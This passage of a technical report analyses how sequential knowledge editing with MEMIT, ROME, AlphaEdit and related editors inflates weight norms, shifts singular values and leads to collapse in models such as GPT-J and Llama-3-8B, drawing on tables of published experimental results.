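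Without the term, a series also gives too little weight to ordinary text. Suppose ten edits share one key and one target, and a single update closes 30 percent of the gap to the target. Ten copies in one batch close 81 percent of the gap, while ten plain updates in a row close 97 percent, because each update penalizes only the change from the current matrix and not the total change from the original. Small errors in the outputs for ordinary text can add up in the same way when different facts have overlapping keys.

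But the extra term does not change how the editor finds its targets. A sequential editor still searches for each target on a model that its own updates have altered, and these recomputed targets drive the feedback loop. Losing earlier facts also need not enlarge a matrix. In the one-row example, the squared norm is 1 after the series and 5 after the batch. These points help explain why including earlier keys did not stop MEMIT's norm growth. The stored keys can also go out of date as edits shift the keys in the upper layers.

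### Experiments with batch size

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues argued for large batches by writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in one batch and comparing the result with 10,000 ROME edits made one at a time. They repeated the comparison with 10,000 zsRE facts, and the last column gives the efficacy on zsRE.

| Model | Overall score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | zsRE efficacy |
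|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 26.4 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 96.7 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 21.0 |

ROME's scores had begun to fall by 32 edits. Even simple fine-tuning scored higher than ROME on zsRE, at 69.6 percent. Meng and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning applying its objective only once.

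The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching, because ROME also differs from MEMIT in editing a single layer and enforcing its targets exactly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a closer test, which used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. The neighborhood score fell continuously and the model lost some of its earlier edits, though it lost almost three times as many with ROME.

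Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, wrote 4,096 facts into Llama-3-8B in every run and varied only the batch size: 4,096 updates of one fact, 64 updates of 64, 16 of 256, 4 of 1,024, or a single batch. They edited only layer 1 (counting from 0), which had given the best results when they made 1,000 separate edits at each layer. Batches of 1,024 worked best. The single batch of 4,096 had the worst efficacy, paraphrase and overall scores, although larger batches did better on the neighborhood score.

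Editing only one layer may be the reason, since one matrix then has to store every fact. The value of $\lambda$ also matters. In tuning runs with batches of 1,024, the overall score was 73.5 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, 86.5 at 50,000 and 50.4 at 500,000. Yoon and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ only at this batch size, which may have helped it score higher than the others.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports the opposite result for MEMIT on QAEdit, a set of question-answering edits. MEMIT did best when it wrote all the requests in one batch, and its performance dropped sharply as the batches got smaller. A form of fine-tuning showed the reverse pattern and did best with one fact per update. The advantage of large batches therefore seems to be specific to how MEMIT combines facts, and to last only while the edited layers have room for them.

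### Interference between updates

In a series, an update made for one fact can also respond to the key of another. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, call the combined effect superimposed noise. They write each single-fact update as a product of two vectors:

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i \beta_i^{T}, \qquad \alpha_i = r_i, \qquad \beta_i = \left(\lambda C + k_i k_i^{T}\right)^{-1} k_i$$

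Here $r_i$ is the residual of fact $i$. For an input $k$, the update adds $(\beta_i \cdot k)\,\alpha_i$ to the output. The activation vector $\beta_i$ determines how strongly an input triggers the update, and the influence vector $\alpha_i$ determines what the update then adds. Ideally, the key of edit $e$ would trigger only its own update. The noise measures the departure from this ideal:

$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \left\|\Delta_e k_e\right\|^2$$

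Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms of the form $(k_e \cdot \beta_i)(\alpha_i \cdot \alpha_j)(\beta_j \cdot k_e)$. Noise is therefore high when a key triggers many unrelated updates and those updates push the output in similar directions. Not all of this noise is error, because the sum includes updates made before edit $e$, whose effects were already present when the editor searched for that edit's target.

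The preprint of this work, *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for Llama-3-8B with one fact per update. The activation columns show the average of $k_e \cdot \beta_i$ over pairs of different edits, where a value of 1 would mean a key triggers an unrelated update in full. AlphaEdit, an editor for long series of edits, includes the term for earlier keys and restricts its updates to directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

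| Edits | Noise, MEMIT | Activation, MEMIT | Activation, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 2,781 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 20,370 | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| 2,000 | 73,090 | 0.396 | 0.003 |
| 3,000 | 111,939 | 0.481 | 0.002 |

Noise is a squared length, and its square root rose from about 1.3 at 200 edits to 53 at 500. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, measured an average target value of length 5.3 on the unedited model. The interference therefore grew from about a quarter of that length to ten times it.

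Wrong activation explains little of this first jump. Between 200 and 500 edits, the number of updates rose 2.5-fold and the average activation 1.5-fold. Even if all the updates had pushed in the same direction, these increases would have multiplied the noise by about 14, but it rose about 1,550-fold. Unless a few activations were far stronger than the average, most of the increase must come from influence vectors that were longer, as the feedback loop predicts, or more alike.

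Activation rose sharply later, between 500 and 1,000 edits. MEMIT's activation vectors depend only on the keys and on a fixed $C$, so the keys must have changed. Edits in the layers below could have changed them.

AlphaEdit kept activation low, but its performance also declined over long series. Cao and colleagues therefore built DeltaEdit, which keeps AlphaEdit's activation vectors but, when interference is high, makes each new influence vector nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 93.9 percent of edits with DeltaEdit, 77.1 percent with AlphaEdit and none with MEMIT. This supports the idea that overlap does harm, although the constraint may also shorten the vectors. The gain on zsRE was under half a point, which Cao and colleagues attribute to that dataset's more varied answers leaving less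 overlap to remove.

### How soon MEMIT fails

Two experiments on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact facts allow a rough comparison of single-fact updates with small batches. Liu and colleagues wrote one fact per update and counted the model as collapsed at the first checkpoint with an overall score of 60 or less. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts in 20 rounds of 100. Editing scores and general abilities held steady at first, fell rapidly after round 10, and had collapsed almost entirely by round 20.

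| Editor | Facts before failure, one per update | Facts before failure, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | About 8,000 |

With batches of 100, the model took two to five times as many facts before it failed, but it failed after fewer updates. With MEMIT, it lasted only 10 to 20 batched updates.

Fewer rounds of feedback can explain part of the delay. Suppose each fact adds 1 percent to the squared norm. With single updates, this growth compounds, and the squared norm doubles after 70 facts. A batch with perpendicular keys adds every contribution to the same starting matrix, so doubling takes 100 facts, or 1.4 times as many. The rest of the delay could come from the way a batch balances overlapping facts, or from differences between the experiments.

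The two studies measured the decline in considerably different ways. Liu and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to the CounterFact score and tested only at intervals, so the model actually collapsed somewhere between the previous checkpoint and 400 edits. Zhang and colleagues judged the decline from the whole course of the editing scores and from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Results on a different dataset give the figure for batches some support. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 zsRE facts into the same model in batches of 100, using six methods, including MEMIT. With most of these methods, the model collapsed well before 3,000 facts.

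However, neither 400 nor 2,000 is a fixed limit for Llama-3-8B. Yoon and colleagues edited only layer 1 of the same model, and after 4,096 facts, series of smaller batches still had better overall scores than the single large batch.

### The rank of the weight difference

Anyone who has the claimed base model can subtract its matrices from those of a suspect checkpoint. For an edited matrix, the weight difference is the sum of all the updates. The rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks, so the limit on each update's rank carries over to the total. After $n$ facts, in one batch or in a series,

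$$\operatorname{rank}(W_{\text{edited}} - W_{\text{base}}) \le \min(n,\, d)$$

where $d$ is the largest rank that the matrix can have. In GPT-J, $W$ is a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, so $d$ is 4,096. The bound applies to each edited layer separately, because every layer receives a share of every fact.

The rank can also be lower than the number of facts. For example, ten facts about Malaysia share one key in the lowest edited layer, so the weight difference there has rank one. In the layers above, a series of updates may shift the key between edits and add further directions.

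A small number of edits therefore leaves a distinctive pattern in the singular values of the weight difference. After 100 edits to GPT-J, at most 100 of the 4,096 singular values can be above zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding in the saved weights adds slight noise in every direction, so in practice the values would drop sharply after the hundredth, but not to zero.

Thousands of edits can remove this mark, because the difference can have full rank once an editor has written 4,096 facts with independent keys and residuals. Meng and colleagues' batch of 10,000 is more than twice that size. Because of the same limit, DeltaEdit protects at most three quarters of the output dimensions, or 3,072 in Llama-3-8B. If it kept each new influence vector perpendicular to every direction that the accumulated difference uses, it would eventually have no directions left.

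The rank of the weight difference is also a poor guide to damage. A series of single-fact MEMIT edits had broken Llama-3-8B by 400 edits, when the rank of the difference was still less than a tenth of its maximum. GPT-J still worked after a single batch large enough to produce a full-rank difference. For a heavily edited checkpoint, the norm of the edited matrix and the distribution of its singular values are more informative.

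## How large the growth is and which layers show it

After thousands of sequential edits with the usual editors, norm ratios range from about 2 to about 200, depending on the editor, the model, the number of edits and how many facts go into each update.

In their comparison of four editors, Gupta and colleagues plotted the norms of GPT2-XL's edited matrices beside those of its other matrices after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits. The norms of the edited matrices differed more from the rest as the number of edits increased.

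In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta and colleagues found that a series of 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B increased the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit. Each editor made 100 updates, so the norms grew by an average of at least 2.3 percent per update with MEMIT and about 0.7 percent with AlphaEdit. The norms probably grew less with AlphaEdit partly because its update formula includes a term for earlier keys. With every batch, this term enlarges the matrix that the formula inverts, which makes later updates smaller.

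### Ten thousand edits to GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with MEMIT and reported exact values for two norms of the edited matrix in layer 3, the lowest layer that MEMIT edits in this model, after every 2,000 CounterFact edits. The L2 norm is the Frobenius norm, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Each update probably wrote 100 facts, as in their main experiments with 10,000 edits.

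Zhang and colleagues do not report the norm ratio or the quantity in the table's last column. This report's author calculated both from their figures.

| Edits | L2 norm | Norm ratio | L1 norm | L1 / (L2 × 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 1 | 688,000 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 53 | 1,370,000 | 0.030 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 82 | 1,750,000 | 0.025 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 123 | 2,290,000 | 0.021 |
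| 8,000 | 13,872 | 131 | 2,510,000 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 199 | 3,920,000 | 0.023 |

The matrix in GPT-J grew far more than those in Llama-3-8B. MEMIT also writes much longer values into GPT-J. On the unedited models, Liu and colleagues measured an average target value of length 63 in GPT-J and 5.3 in Llama-3-8B. The longer values can explain only part of the difference in growth, because a value's effect on the norm ratio also depends on the key's length and the matrix's original norm.

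### A few very large entries

The last column of the table measures how evenly the weight is spread over the matrix. The matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, about 67 million, and the square root of that number is 8,192. The measure would be 1 if all entries were equal in size and 1/8,192 if one entry held all the weight. For entries drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, it is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, which is also the value for the unedited matrix.

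The quantity fell to 0.03 by 2,000 edits and then stayed between 0.02 and 0.03. Over the whole series, the L1 norm grew 5.7-fold and the L2 norm 199-fold. If every entry had grown by the same factor, both norms would have grown equally, so most of the added weight must be in a small number of very large entries.

The L1 and L2 norms also limit how many large entries there can be. Entries of size $t$ or smaller contribute at most $t \times L_1$ to the squared L2 norm. After 10,000 edits, this limit is about half of the squared norm when $t = 56$, so entries larger than 56 must supply roughly half or more. The L1 norm allows at most 70,000 entries that large, about 0.1 percent of the matrix. A typical entry of the original matrix was about 0.013.

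The low rank of each update does not explain this concentration. A single-fact update is the product of an influence vector $\alpha$ and an activation vector $\beta$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\alpha_i\beta_j$. If the entries of both vectors were normally distributed, the quantity for one update would be $0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$, and adding many unrelated updates would move it back toward 0.80. For it to fall to 0.02, the updates must repeatedly put most of their length into the same few rows, the same few columns, or both.

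The update formula gives some reason to suspect that large changes are concentrated in certain columns of $W$. Each column belongs to one neuron of the MLP block, and the formula makes larger changes along directions in key space that ordinary text rarely uses. A neuron that is nearly inactive on ordinary text but active for some edited subjects could therefore receive a very large change. The two norms cannot confirm this because they do not depend on where the large entries lie in the matrix.

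### How the growth slows

In the first 2,000 edits the norm grew 53-fold. A second calculation of the author's own shows how far the later growth fell below this pace. If the norm had kept growing exponentially at the same rate, it would have been 53 times larger after each of the five intervals:

$$53^5 \approx 4 \times 10^8$$

The norm grew 199-fold over 10,000 edits. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits it grew 3.7-fold, by factors of only 1.5, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.5 in the four successive intervals. Over the same range, growth proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ would have given a factor of 2.2, and linear growth a factor of 5.

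Liu and colleagues fitted the exponential law to runs with one fact per update, but larger batches alone would not slow exponential growth, because under the law each batch of 100 facts would still multiply the norm by about the same factor as the batch before. If the law held at the start of the series, the relation between the target values and the size of the matrix must have changed later.

Model collapse is a likely cause. With single-fact MEMIT updates, GPT-J's overall CounterFact score had fallen to 60 or below by 1,600 edits. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-J preferred the new answer for only 54 percent of the facts after 10,000 edits, which is close to chance. The feedback loop depends on gradient descent finding longer and longer target values. In a broken model, changing the residual stream may no longer make the desired answer more likely, so the target values could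 stop growing along with the matrix. If so, most of the measurements in the table come from a model that no longer works.

That leaves only the first interval to test the law on a model that was still at least partly intact, and many different curves fit two points. Individual readings may also be unrepresentative. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the norm oscillated so strongly that Liu and colleagues plotted it only once every 400 edits to make the trend readable. An oscillation could account for the near standstill between 6,000 and 8,000 edits.

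Because the growth slows, estimating the number of edits from a norm ratio is risky. If growth had continued at the average exponential rate of the first interval, the ratio would have reached 199 after about 2,700 edits instead of 10,000.

### The step between neighboring layers

In GPT-J, the edited matrix in layer 3 reaches a norm ratio of 199, while the corresponding matrix in layer 2 stays at exactly 1. The norm ratio therefore changes sharply at each end of the edited range. Gupta and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama-3-8B, where the matrices in layers 4 to 8 grew and those before and after them did not change.

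The growth is limited to the chosen layers, because the editor changes only $W$ in those layers. Layers above the range receive different inputs after an edit, but their weights stay the same. The attention matrices and the other MLP matrices inside the edited layers don't change either. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, usually updates matrices throughout the model.

The position and width of the affected range follow from the editor's settings. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the ranges were:

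| Editor | Layers edited in GPT2-XL | Layers edited in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17 | 5 |
| MEMIT | 13–17 | 3–8 |
| PMET | 13–17 | 3–8 |
| MEND | 45–47 | 25–27 |

ROME leaves a single enlarged matrix, and MEND's changes lie in the last three layers of each model. MEMIT and PMET affect the same layers, so the position of the growth can't distinguish them. Users can also choose which layers to edit, as Yoon and colleagues did when they edited only layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. The position of the growth therefore shows which layers were edited, but it is only weak evidence of which editor was used.

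### Differences within the edited range

The edited layers need not grow by equal amounts. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues report the norms of all five edited matrices in Qwen3-8B for a MEMIT variant they call batch-equivalent. This variant writes one fact at a time, but it fixes the targets in advance and includes the term for earlier keys, so with a single edited layer it would produce the same matrix as one batch.

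| Layer | Norm after 1,000 CounterFact edits | Norm after 10,000 | Increase | Increase with zsRE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 212 | 25% | 24% |
| 5 | 177 | 189 | 7% | 6% |
| 6 | 181 | 189 | 4% | 3% |
| 7 | 182 | 192 | 5% | 4% |
| 8 | 191 | 214 | 12% | 9% |

The lowest and highest layers grew most with both datasets. MEMIT's rule for dividing up the change would suggest a different profile, since any shortfall in the lower layers adds to the shares of the upper ones. But the size of a write depends on the key as well as on the residual. For a single fact, the norm of the update is

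$$\|\Delta\| = \frac{|r|\,|C^{-1}k|}{\lambda + k^T C^{-1}k}$$

Because $k$ and $C$ differ between layers, closing a gap of the same length can take a larger weight change in one layer than in another.

These increases are tiny compared with those in ordinary MEMIT series. The norm in layer 4 rose by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 CounterFact edits. If the first 1,000 edits added about as much, the norm ratio after 10,000 was about 1.3. This supports the idea that recomputing targets on an already edited model causes most of the growth, although the models compared are different.

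It also suggests that one batch of 10,000 facts would leave a much smaller step between layers than a series of 10,000 edits. The figures are only a rough guide to a batch that size, because the editor changed five layers.

The growth in a single layer is a weak indicator of how the edits affect the model's behavior. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in batches of 100, then asked the model about other facts while supplying passages that contradicted its remembered answers. Anand measured the log odds between the passage's answer and the remembered one, focusing on how much they varied from fact to fact. A smaller spread means that the model distinguishes less between facts when choosing between the two answers.

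With false passages, the edits reduced the standard deviation of the log odds to 0.62 of its original value. To find out which layers were responsible, Anand saved the weight differences of the five edited matrices and added them back to the base model in various combinations:

| Weight differences added to the base model | Spread relative to the base model |
|---|---|
| All five layers | 0.62 |
| Any four layers | 0.79–0.85 |
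| Any single layer | 0.97–1.03 |

No single layer reproduced the effect, and leaving out any one layer removed about half of it. The size of the updates alone did not produce it either. When Anand added random low-rank noise that matched the norm of an editor's updates in each layer, the spread stayed at 0.98.

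## How the singular values and directions change

Anand's noise test showed that weight changes of equal norm can have very different effects on a model. One possible reason is that the changes spread differently over the directions of the matrix. The norm does not capture this spread because it depends only on the sum of the squared singular values, which can be the same for a single large value and many small ones.

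Suppose an editor makes 100 single-fact updates, each the product of an influence vector and an activation vector of length 1. Each update then has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 1. Their sum depends on how the vectors line up:

| Influence vectors | Activation vectors | Largest singular value of the sum | Norm of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | All the same | 100 | 100 |
| All the same | Mutually perpendicular | 10 | 10 |
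| Mutually perpendicular | Mutually perpendicular | 1 | 10 |
| Every pair has cosine 0.1 | Every pair has cosine 0.1 | 10.9 | 14.1 |

When all the activation vectors are perpendicular, the norm is 10 whether or not the influence vectors agree, but the largest singular value is 10 if they agree and 1 if they don't.

The last row is closer to what happens in practice. With $n$ updates and a cosine of $c$ between every pair on both sides, the sum has one singular value of $1 + (n-1)c$, and all the others equal $1 - c$. For 100 updates at $c = 0.1$, the largest value is 10.9 and accounts for 60 percent of the squared norm. For 1,000 updates, it is 100.9 and accounts for 93 percent, while the others are still 0.9. A small overlap between all the updates can therefore make one direction dominate a long series.

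Updates of unequal length have a similar effect even without overlap. If 99 perpendicular updates have strength 1 and one has strength 30, the norm is 31.6 and the largest singular value is 30. (The strength of an update here means its largest singular value.)

### Why real updates line up

Influence vectors overlap when different edits need similar changes in the output, such as when their new answers are alike. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which every edit in a series makes the model name Biden as the US president. If every edit produced the same update, $N$ edits would add up to $N$ times that update. A real editor would probably make smaller updates after the first edit, because the model would already give the answer.

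Activation vectors can overlap even when the keys do not. For a single fact, MEMIT's activation vector points in the direction of $C^{-1}k$, which emphasizes the parts of the key that ordinary text rarely uses. Take two keys and the matrix $C$ that they would produce on average:

$$k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -10 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C^{-1}k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

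The keys point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98, but the activation vectors have a cosine of +0.98. If the subjects of many edits share a small component along a rare direction, their updates will accumulate along that direction.

In this example, neither key triggers the other's update, since $k_2 \cdot C^{-1}k_1 = -1 + 1 = 0$. A matrix can therefore develop a large singular value even when the edits don't interfere with one another in the sense of Cao and colleagues.

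Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, compared the singular vectors of 50 randomly chosen MEMIT updates on CounterFact and found considerable overlap. They also measured interference as the length of what all the other updates together add to the output for one edit's key. Ideally this length would be zero, but after 1,500 edits it was about 2.5 for some edits and above 10 for others. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) reports a related effect in repeatedly edited image generators, tracing part of the accumulated noise to overlapping influence vectors.

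To test whether an update's direction matters apart from its size, Cai and Cao edited Mistral-7B with MEMIT and with five variants that they tuned to give summed updates of about the same norm. They scored each method by averaging its success rates on edited facts, on rewordings of those facts, and on keeping unrelated answers unchanged.

| Method | Norm after 500 edits | Score | Norm after 1,500 edits | Score |
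|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 168 | 0.32 | 681 | 0.10 |
| Fewer gradient steps for the target value | 106 | 0.36 | 355 | 0.12 |
| Random entries of each update set to zero | 102 | 0.40 | 367 | 0.13 |
| Random directions removed from each update | 109 | 0.42 | 366 | 0.11 |
| Every update scaled down | 102 | 0.40 | 359 | 0.12 |
| O-Edit+ | 109 | 0.65 | 361 | 0.52 |

O-Edit+ removes from each update the output directions that earlier updates used most. After 1,500 edits, it scored about four times as high as the other variants at the same norm. Reduced overlap between edits may not fully explain the higher score, because O-Edit+ also removes directions that matter for ordinary Wikipedia text.

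### The largest singular value and the condition number

Ma and colleagues tracked the singular values of Llama-2-7B's edited matrices through a series of single-fact CounterFact edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. With all three editors, the largest singular value kept rising while the smallest hardly changed. The condition number therefore rose too, and it rose fastest after many edits.

The limited rank of the updates explains part of this pattern. After $n$ single-fact edits with ROME or MEMIT, at most $n$ singular values can exceed the largest one in the original matrix. The smallest singular value cannot rise above the $(n+1)$-th smallest singular value of the original matrix. It could fall to zero only if the updates happened to cancel the existing weights along some direction.

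Ma and colleagues also give the largest singular value of the summed updates alone:

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, MEND's value grew 9.1-fold, close to the tenfold increase that identical updates would give. MEMIT's grew 3.1-fold, about the square root of ten, which is the growth expected if the updates shared a direction on one side and were perpendicular on the other. Other mixtures of overlap and changing length could produce the same figures, so this match is only suggestive.

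MEMIT's largest singular value jumped from 23 to 935 over the second hundred updates. The largest singular value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of its terms' largest singular values, so these updates must have averaged at least 9.1, more than the first ten edits had reached together. Unless the early updates largely cancelled one another, the later ones must have been much stronger, as the feedback loop predicts.

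### What the perturbation bound can show

Ma and colleagues argue that the rising condition number is what limits a model's ability to withstand edits. To support this, they ask how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value. Let $k$ be the shortest key for which $Wk = v$, and $\tilde k$ the shortest for which $(W + \Delta)\tilde k = v$. The edited matrix has more columns than rows, and its rows are independent. For such a matrix, their bound simplifies to

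$$\frac{|\tilde k - k|}{|k|} \;\le\; \hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|_2}{\|W\|_2} + \Psi\!\left(\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_2\|_2}{\|W\|_2}\right), \qquad \Psi(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value. $E_1$ is the part of the update that acts on inputs to which $W$ responds, and $E_2$ is the part that acts on inputs that $W$ maps to zero. The factor $\hat\kappa$ is at most $\kappa/\gamma$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $W$ and

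$$\gamma = 1 - \kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|_2}{\|W\|_2}$$

must be positive. The theorem also requires the update to be an acute perturbation, which roughly means that it does not reduce the rank of the matrix.

In words, the key may have to move further when the condition number is high and when the update is large compared with the matrix. But $\|W\|_2$ is also the numerator of the condition number, so it cancels:

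$$\kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|_2}{\|W\|_2} = \frac{\|E_1\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

For an update of a given absolute size, the bound therefore depends on the smallest singular value, which hardly changed in the experiments. For example, the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1000, 1)$ have condition numbers of 10 and 1,000, but adding 0.1 to the last entry of either one moves the key for $v = (0, 1)$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.91)$, a change of 9 percent.

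Ma and colleagues infer that the 201st edit is likely to disturb the model much more than the first because the condition number is higher by then. Their bound supports this inference only if the updates grow along with the matrix. The feedback loop gives reason to expect this growth, but the inference then depends on the growing updates rather than on the condition number.

The cancellation also makes the condition on $\gamma$ hard to meet, since $\|E_1\|_2$ must be smaller than the smallest singular value of $W$. Ma and colleagues checked that some of their updates were far smaller than $W$ as a whole, but that does not guarantee the condition holds.

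Even where the bound holds, it is only an upper limit, so a rise in it allows more damage without showing that any occurs. It is also an indirect measure, because it limits how much a key would have to change to make up for an edit. In a real model the key stays the same and the output changes by $\Delta k$, which for a given update does not depend on the condition number of $W$.

The evidence linking the condition number to damage is correlational. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, steep rises in the condition number often came with rapid losses of general ability. They edited one fact at a time and left batch editing for later work.

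### The dominant directions

Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, and an edit can change these directions as well as the value. Zhang and colleagues examined which pairs of directions matter for general abilities in Llama-3-8B. They define the energy of a set of components as the sum of its singular values. The more common definition sums the squares of the singular values, which corresponds to the squared norm.

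The researchers rebuilt the weight matrices from only the strongest components and tested the model on four GLUE tasks. The components holding the top 5 percent of the energy recovered about 62.6 percent of the original performance. Because these components have the largest singular values, they make up fewer than 5 percent of the 4,096 components in the edited matrix. The 62.6 percent figure probably overstates how much ability they preserve, since some of the tasks offer only two answers and a model can score points by guessing.

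Zhang and colleagues then divided the matrices' components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy. In each test, they added random noise with the same Frobenius norm, which affected only the input directions of one group. Noise in the top fifth of the energy sharply reduced general performance, while noise in the bottom 30 percent had little or no effect.

A short calculation helps explain the result. If the noise has norm $\varepsilon$ and affects a group $G$ of input directions $v_j$, the expected squared change in the output for an input $x$ is

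$$\varepsilon^2 \cdot \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G}(x \cdot v_j)^2$$

This is $\varepsilon^2$ times the average squared component of the input along the group's directions. If ordinary inputs had equally large components along all directions, the output changes would be equally large for every group. The difference probably arises because text inputs have larger components along the dominant input directions.

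Noise on the output directions gave a similar pattern, but that test is harder to interpret because the total change in the output is the same on average for every group. The top groups contain fewer directions, so each of their directions receives more noise.

### Twenty rounds of edits

Zhang and colleagues used two measures to see how real edits affect these directions during their series of 20 MEMIT rounds with 100 facts each. Both measures concern the dominant singular subspace, which the paper defines as the components that make up the top 10 percent of the energy.

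Low-rank subspace similarity (LS) compares the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices as wholes. If $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_t$ are the matrices rebuilt from the dominant components before editing and after round $t$, then

$$LS_t = \frac{\langle \hat W_t, \hat W_0 \rangle}{\|\hat W_t\|\,\|\hat W_0\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is flattened into a vector. A value of 1 means they are equal up to scale.

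Singular vector similarity (SS) is the cosine between a dominant singular vector of the edited matrix and each singular vector of the original. The squared cosines with a full set of original vectors add up to 1, so if every cosine is small, the edited matrix's vector is a mixture of many original ones.

| Rounds | Editing scores and general abilities | LS | SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | Stable | Near its initial value | Dominant vectors still close to their original directions |
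| After round 10 | Fall rapidly | No sharp drop yet | Vectors continue to rotate |
| After about round 15 | Continue to fall | Drops sharply | Vectors continue to rotate |
| Round 20 | Almost complete collapse | Low | Vectors nearly perpendicular to their original directions |

Abilities began to fall about five rounds, or 500 edits, before LS dropped sharply, although Zhang and colleagues describe the fall in LS as closely mirroring the loss of abilities. The sharp drop therefore can't have caused the initial decline, but the slower rotation of individual vectors might have contributed to it.

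LS may stay close to 1 even after the edits have considerably damaged the model. If the original dominant part remains intact and the edits add a component perpendicular to it, a new component one third as large as the whole dominant part lowers LS only to 0.95, and one three times as large lowers it to 0.32.

The choice of components could also make the drop look more sudden than the underlying change. If Zhang and colleagues reapplied the 10 percent rule in each round, $\hat W_t$ would contain only a single new component once that component reached 10 percent of the total energy. LS would then fall almost to zero in one step if the new component overlapped little with the old ones.

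For the same reason, a low LS does not prove that the edits destroyed the old directions. If $W = \mathrm{diag}(5, 4, 1)$ and an edit raises the last entry to 10, the strongest component changes from the first to the third. LS is then 0 when only the strongest component is kept, but the matrix still returns the same outputs for inputs along its original top two directions.

AlphaEdit showed the same rotation over a longer series. Its dominant vectors changed little in the early rounds, but by 10,000 edits the highest SS value had fallen below 0.3 and general abilities had collapsed. This suggests that the rotation is not specific to MEMIT, but it does not show whether the rotation or the growth causes the harm.

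### How evenly the rows spread in direction

Another way to describe the matrix is by its rows, each of which produces one coordinate of the output. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu and colleagues used hyperspherical energy, a measure of how evenly the rows spread in direction. It is unrelated to the energy of singular values. To compute it, they rescale every row to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and add up a penalty for every pair of rows:

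$$HE = \sum_{i \ne j} \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-s} = \sum_{i \neq j} \big(2(1 - \cos\theta_{ij})\big)^{-s/2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the rescaled row, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two rows, and $s$ is a positive number that sets how heavily close pairs count. With $s = 2$, a pair at right angles contributes 0.5 and a pair 10 degrees apart contributes about 33, so high energy means that rows cluster together.

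A single-fact update $\alpha\beta^T$ adds $\alpha_i\beta$ to row $i$, so every row receives a multiple of the same vector $\beta$, which explains why rows would cluster. In the example matrix $A$ above, the rank-one update reduced the angle between the two rows from 51 to 35 degrees and raised the pair's contribution from 1.33 to 2.80. If one component grows without limit, almost all rows eventually point along $\beta$ or directly against it.

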